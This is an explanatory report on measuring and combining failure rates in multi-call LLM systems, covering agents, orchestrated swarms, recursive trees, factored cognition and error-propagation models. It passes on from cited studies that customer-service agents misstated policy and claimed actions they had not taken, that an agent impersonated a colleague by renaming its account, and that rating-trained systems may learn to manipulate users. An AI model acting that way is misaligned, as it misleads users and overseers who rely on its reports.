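# Failure rates in tasks split across many model calls: how to define and measure them

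## Tasks split into many model calls

A call is one exchange with a large language model, which takes in text and returns text. Many tasks are too long or too hard for one call, so developers split them up, with one call drafting a plan, others carrying out the parts, and another combining the results. The number of calls can be very large. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 copies of the company's model Claude worked in parallel to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, that could compile the Linux kernel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), published nine months later, reports that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

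Any call can fail. The failure rate of the whole task depends on the failure rates of the individual calls and the dependencies between them.

### How systems divide the work

The simplest way to split a task is within a single call, using a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, to find the price of seven discounted tickets, it writes the full price, then the discount, then the difference. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so an error in the discount can carry into the final price. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) classes such systems as single-context models, because all the steps are in one sequence of text. That sequence has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

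An agent uses tools in a loop. In each round, the model receives the goal and the record so far and picks an action, such as a web search or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Nobody knows the number of steps in advance, and earlier steps may change the environment for later ones. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes an agent for fixing software issues that made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of its starting directory. The developers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. The guide lists "the potential for compounding errors" among the drawbacks of letting a model run on its own.

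In a fixed pipeline, by contrast, a programmer decides in advance which calls happen and in what order. Anthropic calls this a workflow and uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. One call might write an outline, the next check it against a list of criteria, and a third write the document. Between two calls, the programmer can add a gate, which is ordinary code that tests whether the work is still on track. Splitting the task makes each call's job easier, but the user waits longer for the result.

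Several agents can also share a task as a team. In early teams, a designer set the roles and lines of communication in advance. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards swarms, in which one model, the orchestrator, organises the team as the work goes on. It splits the task, creates subagents and merges what they return. For each subagent, it chooses a role, an underlying model, some tools and a portion of the context. According to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this arrangement as a built-in feature. Merging seems to be the weak point. When Gao and colleagues had a language model grade orchestrators on splitting, delegating and merging, the grades for merging were consistently the lowest. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared older and newer swarms that built the database program SQLite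 from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

The last arrangement is a tree of questions, in which a call can pass parts of its question to further calls, and those can do the same. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of whether Tyrnava and Tindaya are in the same country. One call splits the question in two. A second call places Tyrnava in Finland, a third places Tindaya in Spain, and a final call combines the two answers and returns "no".

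*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses a tree of this kind to handle very long inputs. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and shows the top model only a short description, such as the input's length and opening words. The model then writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls a model on each piece, in a loop if needed. One test required work on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. GPT-5 at the head of a tree, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls below, scored 58 with one level of calls and 76 when the system allowed three. The inputs were about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long and fit easily in GPT-5's context window, so the gain came from dividing the work.

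Calls in trees of this kind usually have separate contexts. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, each call opens a fresh context where the model solves the subtask. The system then returns only the answer to the caller and discards the reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same set-up. This keeps every context short, but without the reasoning, the caller has little information to work with when the answer is wrong.

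### Factored cognition and HCH

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, took an interest in trees of questions well before language models could run them. Their interest came from a problem with supervision. Training a system on a task requires someone to tell good performance from bad, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that no one can do this for some tasks. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers who lack a true measure tend to use a substitute such as user ratings, and a system trained hard on ratings may learn to manipulate the users.

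In their proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model. The person poses subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person uses those answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to imitate this combined system, and copies of the improved model help the person in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the combined system as Amp(M), a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the variant it calls imitative amplification, M learns to imitate Amp(M) over repeated rounds of training.

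Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person can hardly judge the designs at a glance, but can ask which is more useful, which costs less and what risks each carries. The question of cost can be split further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. With enough splitting, the questions become small enough for a person to answer, or at least to check.

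Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the assumption underlying all this, which it named factored cognition. The assumption is that people can solve hard problems by combining many small pieces of work, even when the workers doing the pieces do not know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer questions, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. You could clearly do more than you could alone. If each copy also has 100 assistants, the second level alone has 10,000 workers. Ought wanted to know which abilities could be achieved by adding more levels and which would stay out of reach, however large the tree.

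HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes the same tree to its limit. A person called Hugh can put questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* credits Christiano with the first description and connects the concept to iterated amplification. HCH can't be built, but it is an ideal that real systems can approximate more or less closely, and it defines precisely what a person would conclude with unlimited help from equally careful people. Every Hugh in the tree is still an ordinary person who sometimes makes mistakes, and nothing in the definition removes those mistakes.

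Splitting tasks is attractive for alignment because individual steps are easier to check than the whole result. Someone who cannot tell whether a finished transit plan is sound can still tell whether a total follows from three cost estimates. Ought's later primer for programmers contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. When people can see the steps, a bad result gets through only if each step looks acceptable to someone. That can happen, but it is harder than getting a bad result past a person who sees only that result.

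The first of two doubts about the plan is that some thinking may not divide into smaller steps. A fluent translator, for example, relies on a feel for the language that they cannot lay out as a series of small questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not settle this doubt, because they trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a network, and used a hand-written rule instead of a person to split them.

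The other doubt is that more pieces mean more chances to go wrong, even where a task divides cleanly. Splitting helps when it makes the calls easier by more than enough to offset their number. In the same experiments, the combined system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model was on questions one level shallower, because each right answer at the greater depth required several right answers below it. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues asked the model Llama 3 70B to pick out a letter from each word in a list and join the letters. Splitting the list brought no benefit with fewer than 20 words. Somewhere between 20 and 50 words, the split version overtook the best unsplit method, which had a similar amount of computation, but mistakes in the small problems often carried over into the merged answers.

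### Nodes, runs and failures

This report uses the same terms for all of these systems. A node is one call to a model, or one step of a chain of thought or an agent's loop, with its own input and output. A tree is the arrangement of nodes, in which some outputs become inputs to others. The word "tree" is slightly loose, since in some systems a node also uses the output of a neighbour on its own level. A chain is a tree with a single branch. The leaves are the nodes at the bottom, which work directly on the source material, and the root is the node that returns the final output. A run is one execution of the tree from first input to final output. Two runs of the same tree can produce different final outputs, because models usually generate text partly at random.

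A local failure occurs when a node's output is wrong given the input it received. A whole-tree failure occurs when the final output does not meet the task's specification. Either can happen without the other. A leaf may misread a document, but a later node may correct the error so that the run still succeeds. A pipeline can also fail without any local failures if the programmer left out a step the task needed.

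### Two example tasks

Two example tasks have trees of the same shape, each with 13 nodes: nine leaves, three middle nodes that each combine the outputs of three leaves, and a root that combines the outputs of the middle nodes.

| Level | Nodes | Task A: a total | Task B: a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 9 | Read one report and return one figure | Read one trial and return yes or no |
| Middle | 3 | Add three figures | Return the majority of three answers |
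| Root | 1 | Add three subtotals | Return the majority of three answers |

In task A, a company wants its total energy spending, calculated from nine reports from nine sites. If one leaf takes a number from the wrong column, the subtotal above it and the total are both wrong. An addition error also makes the total wrong. Unless errors happen to cancel, all 13 calls have to be right for the total to be right.

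In task B, a doctor wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure and has nine clinical trials to go by. Suppose it does, and that a correct reading of any of the trials gives the answer yes. If one leaf misreads its trial and returns no, the two other leaves under the same middle node outvote it. A middle node can also fail by returning the minority answer, but the root can correct this by returning the majority answer of the middle nodes. If the root fails, there is no higher node to correct the error.

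The two trees have the same number of calls in the same places, and both could use the same model. If each call fails 2% of the time, how often does the whole task fail?

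## What counts as a failure of one call

A failure rate of 2% per call can mean several things. Suppose one leaf in task A takes its figure from the wrong column, while the middle node above it and the root add correctly. Three of the 13 outputs (23%) are then wrong, namely the leaf's figure, the subtotal and the total, but only one of the 13 calls (8%) made a mistake.

### Local and inherited failures

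The leaf has a local failure. The middle node and the root have inherited failures, because their outputs are wrong only as a result of inputs that were already wrong. This distinction helps a developer decide what to repair. A model that reads tables better would have prevented this run's failure, but improving its addition would not have helped.

Inherited failures are hard to spot because the later steps look sound. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of a chain that must find which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the first step picks the wrong starting point, the later steps build on it, and the chain is coherent but ends at the wrong answer.

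Separating the two kinds of failure requires knowing which earlier results a step depends on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models list the premises of each step in a mathematical solution, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to check it. A step has a native error if it contains a miscalculation or a logical slip. It has an accumulation error if it follows validly from its premises but at least one of them is wrong. Checking each step against only its premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. Earlier work had discarded every step after the first mistake, so it did not measure what happened later in a chain.

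Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a rate that leaves inherited failures out. Their step accuracy is the share of cases in which the update from step i−1 to step i is correct, whether or not the result at step i−1 was. In symbols, if rᵢ is the model's result after step i and fᵢ is the operation that the step requires, the step is correct when rᵢ = fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁). Their test task was to keep a running total, as in this short example:

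| Step | Instruction | True total | Model's total | Update correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Add 7 | 12 | 13 | No |
| 3 | Subtract 4 | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | Add 2 | 10 | 11 | Yes |

Step accuracy is 75% here, though only 25% of the totals are right. Step accuracy also combines steps that start from a right total with steps that start from a wrong one. Some models do worse after a mistake, so their step accuracy is lower than their accuracy on correct inputs.

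### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system overwrites the wrong value, never needs it, or has a spare component that makes up for it.

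*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to agents. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. Instead of looking Alex up in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename the account. The errors were the renamed account and the agent's belief that it had asked Alex. The failure came after 22 minutes, when the run ended with nothing copied.

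Whether a wrong result is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a leaf in task A returns a wrong figure, the leaf has failed. For the middle node, that failure is a fault in its input. For the whole tree, the wrong figure is only an error so far, and in task B a wrong answer from one leaf may never make the tree fail. Anyone reporting a failure rate therefore needs to state whether it is for the call or the tree.

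A call can also fail even when the model makes no mistake. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of agents called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the software around the model then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone comparing models might leave these runs out, but a user who relies on the answers should count them.

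### Splitting, answering and combining

Nodes in a tree split the task, work on the pieces, or combine the results, and each job can go wrong in its own way. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) calls the resulting losses task noise, model noise, and aggregator noise, respectively.

A bad split is the hardest of these to see. In both example tasks a programmer chose the split. Suppose instead that a call splits task A and overlooks a tenth site, which the company bought in the spring. All nine leaves read their reports correctly and all four additions are correct, but the total is wrong. Local correctness compares each output with the input that the call received, so it cannot reveal a part of the task that no call received. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task,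 which the team could have answered correctly without answering the user's question.

One way to find out which step went wrong is to replace the sub-answers with true ones. If combining them correctly would still not give the right final answer, the split was bad. If it would, but the combining call gets the answer wrong, that call failed. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which models received the true answers to two sub-questions before they answered the full question.

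An average over all calls can hide a high failure rate in one kind of call. Adding one splitting call to task A brings it to 14 calls. If the splitting call fails 10% of the time and each of the others fails 1% of the time, the average failure rate is only 1.6%, even though the splitting call alone spoils one run in ten.

### Counting mistakes in a computation graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) counted local and inherited mistakes within single calls. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem: multiplying long numbers, working out which attributes belong to which house in a logic puzzle, and picking non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum.

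For each problem they drew up a computation graph, in which each node is a value and links show which values it is computed from. The graph for 7 × 49 contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and finally 343. The models wrote out their intermediate values, and the researchers compared these with the true graph, node by node. A node was fully correct if it and every node leading to it had the right value and came from the right computation. The table shows how they classified the other nodes, using the example of a model that makes an error at 7 × 4.

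| Written step | What happened | Class in Dziri and colleagues | General term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 4 = 27 | Right input, wrong computation | Local error | Local failure |
| 27 + 6 = 33 | Wrong input, right computation | Propagation error | Inherited failure |
| 27 + 6 = 34 | Wrong computation, right value | Restoration error | Local failure that brings about a recovery |
| 27 + 6 = 35 | Wrong input, wrong computation, wrong value | None, as the definitions are worded | Local failure |

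The analysis covered GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its input and a GPT-3 model that the researchers had trained on written-out solutions. Nearly all nodes in the first layers of the graphs were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in the deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. So the models could mostly do the single operations, and many of the wrong values deep in the graph resulted from earlier errors.

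When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size it had not seen in training, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the graph. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many products. They also note that they could not see which parts of the text a model used when it wrote a given value. A written step may therefore not be the computation that produced the next one, which is a problem for any failure rate based on reading a model's steps.

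The models are long out of date, but researchers have since made similar counts. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) labels the premises and the conclusion of each step separately, with a category for correct conclusions from false premises. For agents, Wang and colleagues found that later steps kept and reused the wrong state in 74 of their 95 failed runs. A language model labeled these runs, and people had not yet labeled the same runs under the same protocol.

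### The compositionality gap

A model can answer every part of a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues documented this in 2022 in the GPT-3 family, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong out of those where it gets both steps right separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it again on newer models. One of their tasks was to give the birth year of a book's author. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the first step gives John Boyne and the second gives 1971.

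Larger Llama 3 models had smaller gaps, from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest, but the gap did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering also seemed to help. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. The difference was smaller for two DeepSeek models, with gaps of 41% without reasoning and 31% with it.

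Small models still show a clear gap between answering single steps and combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. They correctly answered 19 or 20 of the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. This fits the evidence, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), that models often find the intermediate fact but fail to use it.

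Larger models have become much better at answering multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9% and 34%. These are accuracies, not gaps, because a model may have answered wrongly by missing one of the single facts.

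Tests of single operations can greatly underestimate how often a call fails when it has to do several. Sinha and colleagues also saw this with their running totals, where models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers but did worse when they had to do both and remember the total. A developer can avoid this problem by giving each step its own call and having ordinary code copy the first answer into the second question, but the extra call can also fail.

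### Right answers from invalid work

A call can also return the right output for bad reasons. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 126 tasks that required analysing a particular patient's hospital records. The benchmark compares the final answer with a reference and also checks the work behind it, such as whether the agent used data from the right patient, hospital stay and period.

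The researchers analysed 1,260 attempts by ten combinations of model and agent software. The final answer was correct in 194, but only 83 of those passed every check on the work. Of the other 111, 55 first failed a check because the agent had linked data to the wrong clinical episode, 51 because the predictive model behind the answer was not good enough, and 5 because the agent had not followed the protocol for predictions. The failure rate is 85% if only the final answer has to be correct and 93% if the work must also pass every check. The strongest system in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave correct answers on 54.0% of the tasks and passed all checks on 29.4%.

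Whether the 111 should count as failures depends on how the result will be used. Zhu and colleagues note that their checks cannot distinguish a lucky match from an answer that would have been the same without the mistake. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to predict the next answer, but not to someone who needs only this one. In task B, a leaf that returned yes without reading its trial would have a failure rate of zero if the drug worked and 100% if it did not.

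In some jobs, how the work is done is part of the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as misstating the company's policy to a customer or claiming to have done something the agent had not. GPT-5 was the judge, so the exact shares depend on its judgement.

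### Outputs with no single right answer

Tasks A and B each have one right answer. Step accuracy is difficult to apply to tasks that don't, such as designing a transit system or drafting a letter, because it assumes that only one update is correct. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic task may have several correct plans, so an agent can depart from the plan it was given and still be right.

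A specification can replace a reference answer. Wang and colleagues describe one with four parts: a goal for the end state, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. Any output that meets all four is a success. But a specification can be wrong too. Cao and colleagues found that some task definitions in the customer service benchmark left out legitimate ways to do the job, and that quirks of the simulated customers produced accidental successes.

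Another language model often judges the outputs, and its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. Suppose a call really fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but rejects 3% of the good outputs. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7%, and more than half of the outputs counted as failures are good. The judge's false alarms make up a larger share of the measured rate when real failures are rarer.

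Anyone who reports a failure rate also has to state how they count calls that return no answer. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. If a leaf returns a message that the table is unreadable, the program can try again or ask a person, but if the leaf returns a plausible wrong number, the next node will add it. Suppose two out of 100 calls return wrong numbers and five return such a message. The failure rate is 7% for a user who needs all 100 figures, but only 2% of the calls put a wrong figure into the total.

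Failures also differ in severity. An energy bill that is off by one euro hardly changes the company's total, while one in the wrong currency may make the total useless. Avižienis and colleagues describe a scale from minor failures, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater. They suggest setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level. This is more informative than a single rate, especially for agents that can spend money or delete files.

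### The choice of unit

A rate also needs a denominator. Suppose two systems do the same job, which would take a person 100 minutes:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 50 | 10 |
| Tokens | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Local failures | 2 | 1 |
| Failures per call | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Failures per 1,000 tokens | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Failures per minute of human work | 0.02 | 0.01 |

System X looks better per call and per token, but it made twice as many mistakes on the same job. A real example comes from *ClinLens*, where the agent programs SelfDebug and Claude Code, using the same underlying model, each passed all checks on about 8% of tasks. SelfDebug used about 46,000 tokens per task and Claude Code about 739,000. Claude Code's failure rate per token was therefore about one-sixteenth of SelfDebug's, although both failed the same share of tasks.

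Human working time has the advantage of not depending on how a system divides the job. The number of calls depends on both that division and the failures themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. The extra calls increase the denominator, which makes the failure rate per call look lower. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions, most of them waiting. Only two, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent, and both were wrong.

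Merging calls changes the failure rate per call even if the work stays the same. Suppose two calls each fail 2% of the time, independently, and either failure spoils the result. If one call does both jobs equally well, it fails 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of the time. The failure rate per call has roughly doubled, but the chance of a good result is still about 96%. Merging can also remove failures from the count. If the second call used to correct some of the first call's mistakes, those mistakes counted as local failures followed by recoveries. After the merger, they are intermediate steps in a call that produces a correct output, so they no longer count as failures.

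The work rarely stays the same when the size of a call changes. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many a model did per turn. Qwen3 32B did worse with few additions per turn and many turns, while Gemma3 12B did best at the two extremes and badly in between. A failure rate for small calls therefore can't simply be converted into one for large calls, which has to be measured separately.

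For the two example tasks, then, the 2% must be the rate at which each call fails locally and without warning while doing its own job in the tree.

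## How failure rates of single calls combine

If a chain has n steps that must all be right, and each step fails with probability e independently of the others, then each step is right with probability 1 − e and the whole run is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is the product rule. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Six Sigma Agent* to show how quickly small failure rates build up. If each step is right 99% of the time, 90.4% of ten-step runs are free of errors, but only 36.6% of hundred-step runs are.

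The rule assumes that every step has the same failure rate, that failures are independent, and that no later step corrects a mistake. The assumption of equal rates matters least. If the rates differ, the whole task's success rate is the product of the steps' individual success rates. In the earlier example of task A with a splitting call, one call failed 10% of the time and the other 13 each failed 1% of the time, so the whole task fails 1 − 0.9 × 0.99¹³, or 21.0%, of the time. Using the average rate of 1.64% for all 14 calls gives nearly the same result, 20.7%.

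Without independence, the failure rates of the steps no longer determine the failure rate of the whole, but they still limit it. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, or ne if each of n steps fails at rate e. The sum can only overestimate this chance, because it counts a run with two failures twice. For 13 steps that each fail 2% of the time, the bound is 26%, and the product rule gives 23%. For 100 such steps the bound is 200%, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 100%. A chain that needs every step also fails at least as often as its worst step.

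### Horizon length

The product rule also gives the number of steps a model can carry out before its chance of an error-free run falls below a chosen level s. If p = 1 − e is the chance that a step is right, this number, called the horizon length, is H = ln s / ln p, rounded up. Sinha and colleagues derive this formula under the same assumptions and stress that they use it only for illustration.

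| Chance that a step is right | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 98% | 35 steps | 6 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 11 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 106 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,932 steps | 1,054 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −e, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / e. Halving the failure rate e therefore doubles the horizon. Raising the success rate from 80% to 80.5% barely changes the horizon, because the failure rate only falls from 20% to 19.5%. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% halves the failure rate and takes the horizon from about 69 steps to about 139.

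Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is. If the horizon keeps doubling, step accuracy goes from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, and each gain is half the last. The formula also makes long horizons hard to predict from short tests. In a test of 1,000 steps, a model with 99.9% accuracy averages one mistake and a model with 99.95% accuracy averages 0.5, so the test can't reliably distinguish them even though the second model's horizon is twice as long.

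### Tasks A and B

In task A, the company's energy total, all 13 nodes have to be right. If each node independently fails 2% of the time, the chance of a correct total is 0.98¹³, or 77%, so about 23% of runs fail.

Calculating the failure rate for Task B, the verdict on the drug, starts at the leaves. A middle node receives a wrong majority only if at least two of its three leaves fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. The middle node's output is wrong if the node fails on a right majority or works properly on a wrong one, which happens 2.11% of the time in total. The root takes the majority of three such outputs, and that majority is wrong 0.13% of the time. Including the root's own failures, the final verdict is wrong 2.13% of the time.

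So the same model, making the same number of calls with the same failure rate per call, fails eleven times as often on one task as on the other because the tasks combine the outputs by different rules.

| Failure rate of each node | Task A fails | Task B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 23% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 75% | 13% |

The tasks also differ in which nodes are worth improving. Perfect leaves would cut task A's failure rate from 23% to 8%, because they would remove nine of its 13 chances to go wrong. In task B they would only cut it from 2.13% to 2.11%, since the votes already remove nearly all the leaves' mistakes. The root causes most of task B's failures, so having ordinary code count the last three votes would cut the failure rate to 0.13%.

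If code replaced the middle nodes too, Task A would still fail 17% of the time. Task B would fail about once in 240,000 runs, but that estimate is unreliable because it depends entirely on the leaves failing independently.

### The calculation for any tree

The same method works for larger trees. Let e be a node's local failure rate, and let F be the chance that its output is wrong for any reason. If the node needs all of its m inputs, and these are wrong with chances F₁ to Fₘ, then

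1 − F = (1 − e) × (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₘ).

If the node needs only enough of its inputs, let M be the chance that too few are right. When m inputs are each wrong with chance f, and the node needs k right ones, M is the sum of C(m, j) × (1 − f)ʲ × fᵐ⁻ʲ for j from 0 to k − 1, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of m. For a yes-or-no answer,

F = e × (1 − M) + (1 − e) × M.

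When many answers are possible, a node that fails on bad inputs will rarely reach the right answer by luck, so F is close to 1 − (1 − e) × (1 − M). The calculation starts at the leaves, where F = e, and works up to the root. Engineers do similar calculations with fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. An "all needed" node corresponds to an OR gate, because any one failure spoils the output, and an "enough needed" node corresponds to a voting gate.

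The calculation is wrong if two branches use the same output. Suppose that in task B one extra call writes the definition of "lowers blood pressure", all nine leaves apply it, and a bad definition turns every correct reading into a no. If that call fails 2% of the time, the whole task's failure rate nearly doubles, to 4.0%. Voting doesn't help, because a bad definition makes all nine leaves wrong together. In task A, a shared call adds one factor to the product, which should be counted only once, however many leaves use it.

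### Errors that a later step corrects

In all of this, a wrong output either spoils the result or gets outvoted. An agent in a long run may also notice a mistake and repair it. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model that has three states. A clean run contains no uncorrected error. A contaminated run contains one that can still be repaired, and a failed run is beyond repair. At every step:

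- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

Suppose q is 0.02, as in the example tasks, and b is 0.05. The table gives the state of a run after 100 steps for different chances of recovery.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
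|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 88% |

With r = 0.5, 84% of runs survive, whereas only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) would if every error were fatal at once. The two columns differ because some surviving runs still contain an error at step 100. If the task ends at that step, those runs give wrong output, so the share of clean runs is the better estimate of success.

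In this model, an error is eventually either repaired or causes permanent failure, and the chance of failure is b / (r + b). With r = 0.5, that is 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. Fatal errors therefore occur at a rate of about 0.02 / 11, or 0.18% per step, and half of the runs survive 396 steps, up from 35. Survival still decays exponentially, but much more slowly, and 17% of the runs survive 1,000 steps.

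If every error can be repaired, as a wrong sum in a draft can, then b = 0 and the share of clean runs falls at first but levels off at r / (q + r), which is 96% here, however long the run gets. Whether long runs are bound to fail therefore depends less on how often a model makes mistakes than on whether some of them can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

These parameters are invented, as are the ones Wang and colleagues use in their illustration. The model also treats all errors alike, although an agent might find an obvious mistake within a step or two and never find a subtle one.

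### Errors that occur together

Independence is the least realistic of the three assumptions. Steps in the same run share a task, a model and often a context, so some runs are harder throughout than others. Suppose each node fails 11% of the time in one run out of ten, and 1% of the time in the other nine. The average failure rate per node is still 2%, but Task A now fails 19% of the time instead of 23%, because more of the errors fall in the same runs and a single error is enough to spoil a run. In a chain of 100 steps, the share of error-free runs rises from 13% to 33%.

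The same change raises task B's failure rate from 2.1% to 2.4%, because a majority goes wrong only when several leaves fail in the same run, and hard cases make that more likely. Shared difficulty therefore lowers the failure rate when every output has to be right, but raises it when only a majority has to be. The increase is small here only because most of task B's failures come from the root.

In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) give an outage in a service that several steps use as an example of correlated failure. They note that real workflows can do worse than the product rule predicts because of such outages, or better because of retries or human help. Outages do not by themselves make the product rule too optimistic, because if the failure rate per call stays the same, concentrating failures in a few runs leaves more runs with no failures.

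Errors can also cause further errors. Suppose that in a chain of 100 steps, each step fails 2% of the time until the first error and 20% of the time after it. The average run has about 12 errors, compared with two if the rate stayed at 2%. But the chance of an error-free run is still 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, because the additional errors occur only in runs that already have one. If one error is enough to spoil the result, the whole-tree failure rate does not change.

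The correct rate for the product rule is the failure rate of steps with no error before them. Multiplying the corresponding success rates step by step gives the exact chance of an error-free run, however the steps depend on one another. Step accuracy is a different rate because it also includes steps that follow a mistake. In these runs, 12% of all steps failed, and using that figure in the product rule would give a wrong prediction of about two error-free runs in a million.

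Once recovery is possible, later errors affect the final result. A model that performs worse after its own mistakes may also be slower to repair them. In the three-state model, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the share of runs that survive 100 steps from 84% to 56%.

### LeCun's argument

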